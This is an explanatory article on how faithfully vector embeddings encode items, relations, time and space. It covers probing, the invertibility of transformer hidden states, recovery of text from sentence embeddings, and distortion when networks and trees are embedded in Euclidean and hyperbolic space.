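# Can vector embeddings faithfully encode relations, time and space?

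## What an embedding is and what it means for one to be faithful

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, that represents an item such as a word, a sentence, an image or a place. Search engines, translation programs and chatbots use embeddings because neural networks can only process numbers. The length of the list is the embedding's dimension, written d, and is usually between a few dozen and a few thousand.

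The term "embedding" comes from mathematics, where it means placing one structure inside another so that the first structure is preserved. Computer scientists use the term more loosely and call any vector that represents a word a word embedding, whether or not the vectors preserve the relations among words, their order in time or their layout in space. That they do so has to be proved or measured in each case.

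### How an item becomes a vector

The simplest embedding method is a lookup table with one row of numbers per word, and the numbers come from text. In the 1950s, linguists proposed that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, traces it to Joos, Harris and Firth, who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear near the same words. A reader who doesn't know the word "ongchoi" but sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty sauces", where "spinach" and "chard" also appear, can guess that it is a leafy green.

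A computer can apply the idea by counting which words occur near each other. In a Wikipedia corpus, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" occurs near "cherry" 2 times and near "digital" 1,670 times. Each word's counts form a long row, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and almost all the entries are zero.

Word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, represents each word as a short vector of 50 to 1,000 numbers. It starts with random vectors and adjusts them as it works through a body of text. When "jam" occurs near "apricot", the program makes their vectors slightly more similar and shifts the vector for "apricot" away from those of a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". After enough text, words that occur near the same words have similar vectors. The vectors depend on co-occurrence statistics,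 meaning how often pairs of words appear near each other compared with chance. Word2vec embeddings are static, so each word has the same vector in every sentence.

A static embedding gives a word the same vector in every context. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the problem with two sentences, one saying that a chicken didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired, and the other that it didn't cross because "it" was too wide. "It" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but has the same static vector in both.

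A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes a fresh vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. It looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, then passes the vectors through a stack of roughly a dozen to a hundred layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention scores how well the current token matches each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and mixes information from the earlier tokens into the current vector in those proportions. The vector for "it" thereby takes in something from "chicken" and something from "road". A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. To get a single vector for a whole sentence, engineers commonly average the hidden states of its tokens or use that of one designated token.

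### One number per word, or many

Three words and some made-up numbers show two ways of coding.

| Word | One-hot code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |
| dog | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 2) |
| car | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 2) |

A one-hot code reserves one number for each word. A distributed representation uses all the numbers to represent every word, so no single number means "cat".

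The usual way to compare two vectors is to take their inner product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Under the one-hot code, the inner product of any two different words is 0, so a cat is as unlike a dog as it is unlike a car. Under the distributed code, the inner product is 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8 for cat and dog and −2 + 4 + 2 = 4 for cat and car, so cat is more similar to dog than to car.

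Cosine similarity is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so "cat" has length √(4+4+1) = 3, as do "dog" and "car". The cosine of "cat" and "dog" is 8/(3×3), about 0.89, and that of "cat" and "car" is 4/9, about 0.44. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Scaling matters because frequent words have larger counts and so longer vectors, which inflates their inner products with all other words. If every entry for "dog" doubled, its inner product with "cat" would double too, but the cosine would stay at 0.89. With the real Wikipedia counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

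Distributed codes are also far more compact. A one-hot code for 50,000 words needs 50,000 numbers per word, while a distributed code commonly uses a few hundred. With so few dimensions, the word vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap.

### Four tests of faithfulness

Someone who calls an embedding faithful may be making any of four claims:

- It is *distinct*: different items get different vectors.
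- It is *readable*: a simple decoder can recover the property of interest from the vector.
- It is *structure-preserving*: relations among the items reappear as relations among the vectors.
- It is *used*: the behaviour of the system depends on the property as the vector encodes it.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, draws a similar set of distinctions. It separates whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for a goal, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. The signals that leave the retina, for example, carry information in an unusable format. They contain what is needed to tell a cat from a chair, but a linear decoder cannot extract it, and the brain needs several further stages of processing. An encrypted file is the extreme case, since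 it represents its contents only for someone with the key. Whether information is readable therefore always depends on the decoder. Distinctness is a much weaker requirement, and researchers have proved that transformers almost always meet it.

In *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*, Dai (2020) treats a relation as a set of ordered pairs. For example, "the next day" contains (Monday, Tuesday) but not (Monday, Sunday). Relations can also be combined, so applying "the next day" twice gives "two days later". A representation preserves the structure of relations if representing the combination of two relations always gives the same result as combining their representations.

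The relation among the vectors can differ in kind from the relation among the things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells, neurons that fire when a rat is at a particular spot. Cells for adjacent spots excite each other strongly, so excitation stands in for nearness. Williams also points out that almost any structure mirrors almost any other if there is enough freedom in how their parts are matched. On his account, a correspondence counts as representation only if the system uses it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. In several models of route planning, rats use the correspondence between excitation and nearness in this way.

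### Five cities on a line

Suppose five cities, A to E, lie along a straight road, each 100 kilometres from the next. The table gives each city two made-up vectors. The first is a pair of numbers picked at random, and the second is chosen with more care.

| City | Position (in 100 km) | Random vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (4, 1) | (1, −1) |
| B | 1 | (−3, 2) | (3, −1) |
| C | 2 | (1, −4) | (0, 3) |
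| D | 3 | (−2, −3) | (5, 1) |
| E | 4 | (3, 3) | (2, 6) |

The random vectors are all different, so a program with a list of them could identify each city and look up its position without error. But the distances between the vectors do not match the distances along the road. A and E, at opposite ends of the road, have the closest pair of vectors, about 2.2 apart, while the neighbours A and B are about 7.1 apart. The embedding is therefore distinct but does not preserve structure. Adding dimensions would not help. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, explain that two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so random vectors in 1,000 dimensions would put all five cities about equally far from one another.

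To find out whether position can be read from an embedding, researchers train a linear probe, a small model separate from the network under study. The probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get its prediction. Training chooses the weights that give the best predictions on known examples. The probe predicts a number if the property is a quantity such as latitude, and is called a classifier if the property is a category such as noun or verb. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the earliest studies of this kind, in 2015, trained classifiers on static word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

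The usual score for quantities is R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. On the second set of vectors, a probe with both weights equal to ½ and no constant predicts 0, 1, 1.5, 3 and 4 for A to E. The only error is 0.5, at C, so the squared errors sum to 0.25. The true positions have a mean of 2, and their squared distances from it sum to 4+1+0+1+4 = 10, so R² is 1 − 0.25/10 = 0.975. A probe that always predicted 2 would score 0, and one that predicted the positions in reverse order would score 1 − 40/10 = −3. On the random vectors, the best possible weights give an R² of about 0.004.

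The second set of vectors also shows that position can be readable even when the distances between vectors don't preserve its structure. Position can be read almost perfectly, but C's vector is nearer to A's (4.1) than to B's (5.0), although C is twice as far from A as from B on the road. Position occupies one direction in the space, and whatever else the vectors encode shifts them along the other. A real embedding of a city must also encode its language, size and fame, which can easily affect the overall distances more than geography does.

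### What a successful probe leaves open

A high score can come from the probe alone. If each of the five cities had four random numbers instead of two, a linear probe could almost always fit their positions exactly, because four weights and a constant make five adjustable numbers for five targets. R² would be 1 even though the vectors contained no geographic information. The error would show up only when the probe was tested on a sixth city, so the scores that matter come from examples held out of training.

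Even held-out scores need a comparison. Belinkov reports that a probe can decode a good deal from the features of networks with random weights. He also describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels and measured how well a probe could learn them. The gap between the real and control scores, which they call selectivity, tends to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones, a sign that complex probes memorise. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that the most powerful probe is the right one for estimating how much information a vector contains. The two sides are largely measuring different things. A powerful probe estimates whether the information is there at all, which is close to testing whether the vectors are distinct, while a linear probe tests whether the information is readable.

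Neither kind of probe can show whether the network uses the information the probe finds, because the probe and the network learn separately. Belinkov cites an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes such information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing. However, Lovering and colleagues found that the more easily a probe could extract a property, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with it. This is some evidence that networks use what probes find, but it is still a correlation.

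To show that a model uses the information in a vector, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the vector, for instance by moving it along the direction the probe found, and check whether the output changes to match. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes a general problem with probing, which is that it relies on what information is present instead of what is used, and says that interventions sometimes help. Whether a system uses information also depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a pattern of activity represents a property only if the system uses that information to perform a given task, and objects that tying representation to tasks makes the findings less general. This loss of generality matters for a language model's vectors, because a network might use a city's location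 when asked for directions and ignore it when asked for a poem.

### Why relations, time and space are hard

Embeddings handle similarity best, but similarity has no direction. The inner product and the cosine of two vectors are the same in either order. Many relations do have a direction: Paris is the capital of France, but France is not the capital of Paris. A symmetric score cannot distinguish these two claims, so the direction has to come from something else, such as the difference between the vectors, which changes sign when they are swapped. A high similarity also does not identify the relation. For example, "glass" is close to both "gin" and "silicate", but for different reasons.

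Time adds order and duration. If one event precedes another and that one precedes a third, the first must precede the third, but an embedding that gets each neighbouring pair right can still distort the sequence as a whole. Some parts of time also repeat in cycles, as the days of the week do. Dai shows that this rules out one natural scheme, which adds the same "next day" vector to each weekday's vector to get the next. Adding it seven times must lead back to the starting day, which is possible only if the "next day" vector is zero, and then all the weekdays have the same vector.

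Encoding space takes at least two coordinates and a metric, a rule that gives every pair of places a distance consistent with all the others. On a map, two towns that are each 10 kilometres from a third are at most 20 kilometres apart. Similarities among word vectors constrain each other far more loosely. Karlgren and Kanerva note that in a high-dimensional space an angle of 70 degrees already marks a notable connection, but two words that are each 70 degrees from a third may be unrelated, as with gin and silicate. They conclude that only the local neighbourhoods in such a space carry meaning and that there is little reason to expect any in its global layout. This casts doubt on whether embeddings can encode a map, which depends on global layout. The main evidence against their conclusion comes from linear probes that recover latitude and longitude from the hidden states of language models.

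## Storing any discrete item in a vector without loss

Any discrete item, such as a word, a book or a computer program, can be written as a string of bits. The strong claim is that a vector of continuous numbers can store any such string exactly and return it. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved an extreme version in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, showing that a network of fixed size can "encode unbounded information" in the activation values of its neurons if those values have unlimited precision. Later researchers have proved or measured weaker versions for the language models and search tools in use today. These weaker results matter more in practice because nobody designed the vectors in those systems as storage.

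### Packing a string of bits into one number

Siegelmann and Sontag wanted to show that a finite network can compute whatever a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, which a network with a fixed number of neurons can store only in the neurons' values. They split the tape at the reading head into two stacks, which are lists that can be changed only at the top, and stored each stack as one number between 0 and 1.

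Their code writes the bits as base-4 digits after the point, using 1 for the bit 0 and 3 for the bit 1. The string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. To read the top bit of a stored number q, the network computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. To remove that bit b, it computes 4q − 2b − 1.

| Stored number q | 4q − 2 | Bit read | q after removing the bit |
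|---|---|---|---|
| 0.859375 | 1.4375 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| 0.4375 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The number 0 stands for an empty stack, so decoding ends there and gives 101. Putting a new bit on top takes a similar formula, q/4 + b/2 + 1/4. Each of these operations is a weighted sum with a cut-off, which is what an artificial neuron ordinarily computes. Because of the unusual choice of digits, a string that starts with 0 has a code between 1/4 and 1/2, and a string that starts with 1 has a code of at least 3/4, so a neuron can tell them apart without a perfectly sharp threshold. In plain binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close together. With this code, 1,058 neurons are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program.

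Longer strings need more precision. Each added bit shrinks the gaps between codes fourfold, so two ten-bit strings that differ only in the last bit have codes about 0.000002 apart. Errors also grow fourfold with every bit removed. If the stored 0.859375 is off by 0.02, the error is 0.08 after one removal, and the next reading gives 0.07, which is neither 0 nor 1. Computers usually store a number as a 32-bit float, which has 24 significant binary digits. Each bit of the string takes up one base-4 digit, or two binary digits, so the float is full after 12 bits. Storing strings of unlimited length would need unlimited precision, which no physical computer has.

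### How much a whole vector can hold

A vector contains many numbers, so it can store much more information than a single number. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* calculates that a typical sentence embedding, with 768 numbers of 32 bits each, holds 24,576 bits. No code can store more, because only 2 to the power 24,576 such vectors exist.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, convert a vector's capacity in bits into a length of text. A token from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, so a vector of d numbers with b bits each can hold at most d × b / log₂ V tokens. Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, or about 17 bits per token. A vector of 24,576 bits can therefore hold about 1,450 tokens, roughly two or three pages. Beyond that length, there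 are more possible texts than vectors, so some texts must share the same vector.

The bound counts every possible string of tokens, including gibberish. Real text is partly predictable, so it needs fewer bits. Kuratov and colleagues tested how close a real model can come to the bound. They froze a language model, placed one vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector separately for each text until the model reproduced the text. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, with at least 99% of them correct. For strings of random words, which the model cannot predict, the limit fell to 792 tokens.

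The 1-billion-parameter model stored up to 512 tokens in one vector, against a theoretical maximum of 1,931 for a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers. At 512 tokens, the vector supplied only about 2,100 of its possible 32,768 bits, and the model's knowledge of English supplied the rest of the information needed to reproduce the text. Kuratov and colleagues report that trained encoders losslessly compress at most about ten tokens into each vector, so vectors that store long texts exist, but ordinary training does not find them.

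### Why different prompts get different hidden states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to last-token hidden states in a decoder-only transformer is almost always injective, meaning that any two different prompts have different states. In these models, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, and the last token's hidden state is used to predict the next token. The result holds with probability 1 if the weights start out random and training runs for any finite number of steps, even though attention averages over tokens and normalisation discards the mean and scale of each vector.

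This is consistent with the losses inside the network. Squaring merges 2 and −2 but still gives different results for 1, 2 and 3. Likewise, a transformer can merge many points of a continuous space and still keep all the prompts it can receive distinct, because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length.

The proof considers the weights for which two given prompts would collide, meaning that they map to the same vector. Suppose a toy network has a single weight w and maps one prompt to w and another to w². The two collide only if w = w², so w must be 0 or 1. A weight drawn from a bell curve has probability zero of being exactly 0 or 1.

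A transformer has billions of weights, but the same reasoning applies because its parts are real-analytic functions. Near any point, such a function equals a convergent power series, as sine and the exponential do. The squared distance between the states of two prompts is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like isolated points on a line or a curve in a plane.

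One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere", and Nikolaou and colleagues constructed one. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can reduce the last state to that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the mismatch and copy the token there. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different last states with probability 1.

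The probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, which is a real-analytic operation. The collision set has zero volume, and because the operation is real-analytic, so does the set of weights that a step can move into it.

A designer can still force collisions by giving two vocabulary items identical embeddings, which makes any prompts that differ only in those items indistinguishable. Identical position embeddings can do the same for prompts that differ only in word order. The proof also does not cover functions that are not smooth, including quantization, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid.

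The theorem guarantees a difference but not its size, and a computer can't reliably detect a difference smaller than its rounding error. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions in six language models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted distances below about 0.000001 as collisions and found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. In a harder test on two of the models, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs of the resulting states per model. They found no collisions in that test, or when they rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits, although the proof does not cover rounded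 weights.

These tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and testing all of them would find some that share a state. With Llama's vocabulary, a state made of 768 32-bit numbers has too few possible values to be different for every prompt longer than about 1,450 tokens. The theorem avoids this limit only because it assumes that weights and states are real numbers with unlimited precision.

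### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

If every prompt has its own state, a search over all prompts would find the one that produced a given state. For a ten-token prompt and the 32,000-token vocabulary of Mistral-7B, another open language model, that search covers about 10⁴⁵ candidates. SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on their theorem, avoids this search by using the hidden states at every position instead of just the last.

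The state at the first position depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state, and that token must be the right one. With the first token fixed, the state at the second position depends only on the second token, and so on to the end. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering ten tokens takes at most 10 × 32,000 = 320,000 trials. If only the last state is available, the first token can't be checked before guessing all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues say recovery from the last state is possible in principle and leave an efficient method to future work.

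In practice SIPIT needs far fewer trials than the maximum. It replaces the unknown token with a vector, adjusts that vector to reduce the mismatch with the observed state, and tries the real tokens nearest to it. On Mistral-7B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered all 50 test prompts, trying an average of 0.19% of the vocabulary, or about 60 tokens, per position. On the older GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens, some of them random strings. This took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with over an hour when trying tokens in random order. The method also tolerates some noise, as long as the error in each state is less than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidates.

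Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released SIPIT code on 100 prompts of ten tokens and also recovered every one. Their own variant, which fully adjusts the vector before it picks a real token, recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates per position. It recovered nearly all content words. Most of its failures were common function words, whose embeddings are distinct but lie in a crowded part of the space, which makes them harder to tell apart.

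### Recovering text from sentence embeddings

A search engine or document database usually stores one vector for a whole passage, rather than one for each position. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that such a vector keeps much of the wording of a short text, although operators of these systems have often assumed that it keeps only the gist.

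Vec2text first uses one network to guess the text from its embedding. It then embeds the guess and gives that embedding to a second network, along with the target embedding and the difference between the two. The second network produces a better guess, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the target is a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess has the right name but a birth in Erlangen in 1974, and its embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second guess has the right year but the wrong day and town, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The fourth guess matches the original exactly, including the punctuation.

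On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded by GTR-base, a 768-dimensional model, the method's first guess was almost never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidate texts kept at each round, it recovered 92% of the passages exactly. Most of this improvement came from the repeated comparison. When the method kept only one candidate, 50 rounds produced 52% exact matches with the comparison and 4.2% without it.

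From embeddings made by OpenAI's ada-002 model, vec2text recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of texts of about 81. The vectors have enough capacity for the longer texts, since 81 tokens need fewer than 1,400 bits and an ada-002 vector has 1,536 numbers. The experiment doesn't show whether the embedding model discards details of longer texts or the decoder fails to extract them.

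*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) reproduced the main result with the released decoders, which recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token texts. Decoders worked best at the length they were trained on. The original 32-token decoder for ada-002 was not public, and the 128-token version recovered only 4.8% of short texts, compared with 60.9% for the original. The reproduction also recovered 36% of the easy passwords in a leaked collection and 4% of the hard ones, so the embeddings preserve some strings that have no meaning.

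Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text decoders for two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base. They tested each on five categories of text, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters per category. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

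| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The rates are far below 92%, but they depend on how the decoders were trained and run, so they do not show that newer embeddings contain less. GTR-base, which gave 92% in 2023, gives only 9% here on Wikipedia text. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction, kept one candidate at a time, and trained their decoders on web passages. Many of the health questions follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder could partly guess without the embedding, and the experiment had no run without embeddings to measure this.

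Embeddings store a text's exact wording in fine differences between vectors that similarity search barely uses, so small disturbances can remove much of the wording while mostly preserving the general topic. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to GTR-base embeddings, search quality fell by about 2%, while the overlap between the recovered text and the original fell to 13% of its former value. Seputis and Langerak rounded each number in the vectors to 8 bits. On a collection of arguments, search quality stayed the same, while the overlap score dropped from 59 to 19.

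### Distinct vectors and related meanings

Language models give different prompts different vectors, and sentence embeddings appear to do the same for short texts. This evidence meets the first of the four tests of faithfulness. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that last-token states "faithfully encode the full input", but that is true only if "faithfully" means that different inputs get different states.

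The evidence that a simple decoder can read the stored information is weaker. The base-4 code is readable by design, with one neuron per bit. But recovering a prompt from hidden states takes a search that runs the model itself, and recovering a sentence takes a specially trained network of about 235 million parameters and many rounds of correction. These recoveries also don't test whether a language model uses the information in its own computation. The stored bits do steer the computation in Siegelmann and Sontag's network, because they built it that way.

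A lossless code can fail to preserve structure, as the base-4 code shows. Suppose a program encodes each letter in five bits and packs each word's bits into one number. "Cat" and "car" begin with the same two letters, so their codes are less than a millionth apart, while the codes for "cat" and "dog" are more than 0.02 apart. Distance between codes therefore reflects spelling rather than meaning. Tensor product representations, which bind each item to its place in a sentence or tree, preserve grammatical structure by design, but they do not guarantee that similar items have similar vectors.

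Sentences that state different facts can also have very similar vectors. The guess that gave Nabo Gass the wrong birthday and town had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the correct sentence. An exact decoder can still tell the two apart, but a search engine that ranks by cosine could give them nearly equal scores.

The clearest reason not to infer meaning from distinct vectors is that the injectivity theorem holds even for an untrained transformer with random weights. Such a network gives "cat", "dog" and "car" different vectors although it has not learned that cats resemble dogs more than cars.

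## Which hierarchies and networks keep their distances in vector space

Mathematicians know the limits of vector embeddings more precisely for distance than for any other relation. The distance between two nodes in a network is the number of links on the shortest path between them. In a family tree, two sisters are two steps apart, by way of their mother. An embedding matches the network perfectly if every distance between vectors is the same multiple of the distance between the corresponding nodes. This is impossible for most networks, so researchers measure how much an embedding distorts the distances.

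The usual measure is distortion. Each pair of nodes has a ratio, the distance between their vectors divided by their distance in the network, and the distortion is the largest ratio divided by the smallest. A distortion of 1 means that the embedding preserves all proportions. The random vectors for the five cities on a straight road have a distortion of about 14, because they put the neighbours D and E 7.8 apart and the two ends of the road only 2.2 apart. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) points out that enlarging the whole embedding doesn't change its distortion. The paper also uses an average version, which gives the typical percentage error of a distance instead of the worst case.

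### Two small networks that do not fit

In a ring of four nodes, neighbours are 1 apart and opposite nodes are 2 apart. Placing the nodes at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 keeps neighbours 1 apart but puts opposite nodes only √2, or about 1.41, apart. The ratios of embedded to original distance are 1 and about 0.71, so the distortion is √2.

No arrangement does better, even with more dimensions. For any four points in a Euclidean space (ordinary flat space with any number of dimensions), the squares of the two diagonals add up to at most the sum of the squares of the four sides. If an embedding of the ring is scaled so that its smallest ratio is 1, each diagonal is at least 2 long, and their squares add up to at least 8. The squares of the four sides must then also add up to at least 8, so at least one side is √2 or longer when it should be 1.

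A centre with three leaves also fails, although it has no ring. Each leaf is at distance 1 from the centre and 2 from the other leaves. Two leaves can be exactly 2 apart only if the centre is the midpoint between them. If the centre is the midpoint between leaves 1 and 2 and between leaves 1 and 3, then leaves 2 and 3 are the same point. The arrangement with the least distortion puts the leaves at the corners of an equilateral triangle around the centre, where they are √3 apart. The distortion is then 2/√3, about 1.155. With k leaves it is √(2 − 2/k), which approaches √2 as k grows. Every hierarchy with a branching point contains such a star, so none fits into flat space without error.

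### How distortion grows with the size of the network

Adding dimensions cannot remove the distortion in the ring or the star, but distances that fit into Euclidean space can be closely approximated in few dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that, up to a constant factor, log n / ε² dimensions are enough to preserve all distances among n points in Euclidean space to within a fraction ε. A random projection achieves this with high probability. Going from a thousand points to a million doubles this number of dimensions, and halving the permitted error quadruples it.

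The lemma does not guarantee that rankings are preserved. If two documents are at distances 1.00 and 1.01 from a query, a 5% error can swap their order. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo note in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) that such errors may flip almost all comparisons in a collection.

The general result for distances that do not start out in flat space is a theorem Jean Bourgain proved in 1985. As Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020) summarise it in *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks*, any n points with a consistent set of distances, including the nodes of any connected network, fit into a Euclidean space of about log n dimensions with a distortion of at most about log n. This guarantee is weak for large networks, since with a distortion of 20, nodes 20 steps apart could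 be placed as close together as neighbours.

In 1995 Linial, London and Rabinovich showed that expander graphs reach Bourgain's bound, up to a constant factor. In an expander with n nodes, each node has only a few links, but every group of up to half the nodes has many links to the rest. Most pairs of nodes are about log n steps apart. But in flat space, the many links between groups keep the typical distance between two nodes within a fixed multiple of the typical link length, however many dimensions the embedding has. Most pairs therefore end up only a few link lengths apart instead of about log n.

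Trees are much easier to embed. Bourgain also proved that a complete binary tree, in which every node has two children down to a fixed depth, needs a distortion of at least about √(log log n), and Matoušek later showed that every tree has an embedding with distortion of at most this order. From a thousand nodes to a billion, log₂ n rises from 10 to 30, while √(log₂ log₂ n) rises only from 1.8 to 2.2. The distortion can therefore grow without limit, but it need not be large for any tree that fits in a computer.

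### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

Matoušek's result allows the embedding any number of dimensions, but a low-dimensional space has too little room for a large branching tree. A binary tree has 2²⁰, or about a million, nodes at depth 20. A flat disc of radius 20 has room for fewer than 1,700 points at least 1 apart, so most of those nodes must crowd together. *Euclidean Crowding-Driven Adaptive Euclidean-Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (2026) describes the result as a trade-off between stretching parent-child links and squeezing unlinked nodes together.

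Hyperbolic space is curved, and the amount of room in it grows exponentially with distance from the centre, just as the number of nodes in a tree grows with depth. A circle of radius 20 has a circumference of about 126 in the flat plane and about 1.5 billion in the hyperbolic plane. Near the centre the two planes are almost the same. Farther out, the shortest path between two points in different directions bends inward and passes close to the centre, much as the path between two cousins in a family tree runs through their grandparents.

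A star with three leaves shows the effect. If the leaves lie in three evenly spaced directions around the centre, each at distance 1 from it, they are √3 (about 1.73) apart, while the path between any two of them in the graph has length 2.

| Length of each link | Distance between leaves (should be twice the link) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plane, any length | 1.73 × the link | 1.155 |
| Hyperbolic plane, 1 | 1.79 | 1.119 |
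| Hyperbolic plane, 5 | 9.71 | 1.030 |
| Hyperbolic plane, 10 | 19.71 | 1.015 |

The distortion falls towards 1 as the links get longer, which cannot happen in flat space, where enlarging a figure leaves its proportions alone.

Rik Sarkar used this in 2011 to embed any tree in the hyperbolic plane with a distortion arbitrarily close to 1. The construction puts the root at the centre and spaces its children evenly on a circle of radius τ around it. For each child in turn, it shifts the plane so that the child is at the centre, spaces the grandchildren evenly on a circle of radius τ, leaving one slot for the parent's direction, and shifts everything back. The shifts preserve all hyperbolic distances, so every link has length τ. De Sa and colleagues guarantee a distortion of at most 1 + ε by setting τ = 2(1 + ε)/ε × ln(2m/π), where m is the largest number of links at any node.

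### The price in numerical precision

Computers usually store hyperbolic points in the Poincaré disk, which maps the entire hyperbolic plane inside a circle of radius 1. A point at hyperbolic distance r from the centre is about 2e⁻ʳ from the edge, so its coordinates need more digits the farther out it is. At a distance of about 38, rounding to ordinary 64-bit numbers puts the point on the edge.

Sarkar's trees reach that limit quickly. In a binary tree each node has at most three links, so guaranteeing a distortion of 1.1 requires links of length 2 × 11 × ln(6/π), or about 14. The third generation is then about 43 from the centre, which is too far. The guarantee is conservative, and shorter links often work well enough, but De Sa and colleagues proved that in any construction the number of bits per coordinate must grow in proportion to the longest path in the tree. It grows only with the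 logarithm of the number of links per node, so long chains need more bits than short, bushy hierarchies.

They tested the construction on WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns by kind, with "dog" under "animal". With only two dimensions, the embedding scored 0.989 on mean average precision, which measures how reliably a node's true neighbours rank ahead of other nodes by distance and has a maximum of 1. The best earlier hyperbolic embedding, trained by Nickel and Kiela in 2017, scored 0.87 with 200 dimensions. But the two-dimensional embedding needed almost 500 bits for each coordinate, whereas 32 bits were enough with ten dimensions.

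As in the base-4 code, a few very precise numbers do the work of many, but here the distances between the points mean something.

### How hyperbolic embeddings do on real hierarchies

Van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, embedded four evolutionary trees in ten dimensions. They improved Sarkar's construction by spacing each node's children more evenly, then ran it with ordinary 64-bit numbers, which carry 53 significant bits, and with sums of several such numbers, which carry 417. The table gives the worst-case distortion.

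| Tree | 53 bits | 417 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mosses | 9.42 | 1.06 |
| Weevils | 2.03 | 1.04 |
| European carnivores | 11.7 | 2.03 |
| Lichens | 23.5 | 3.30 |

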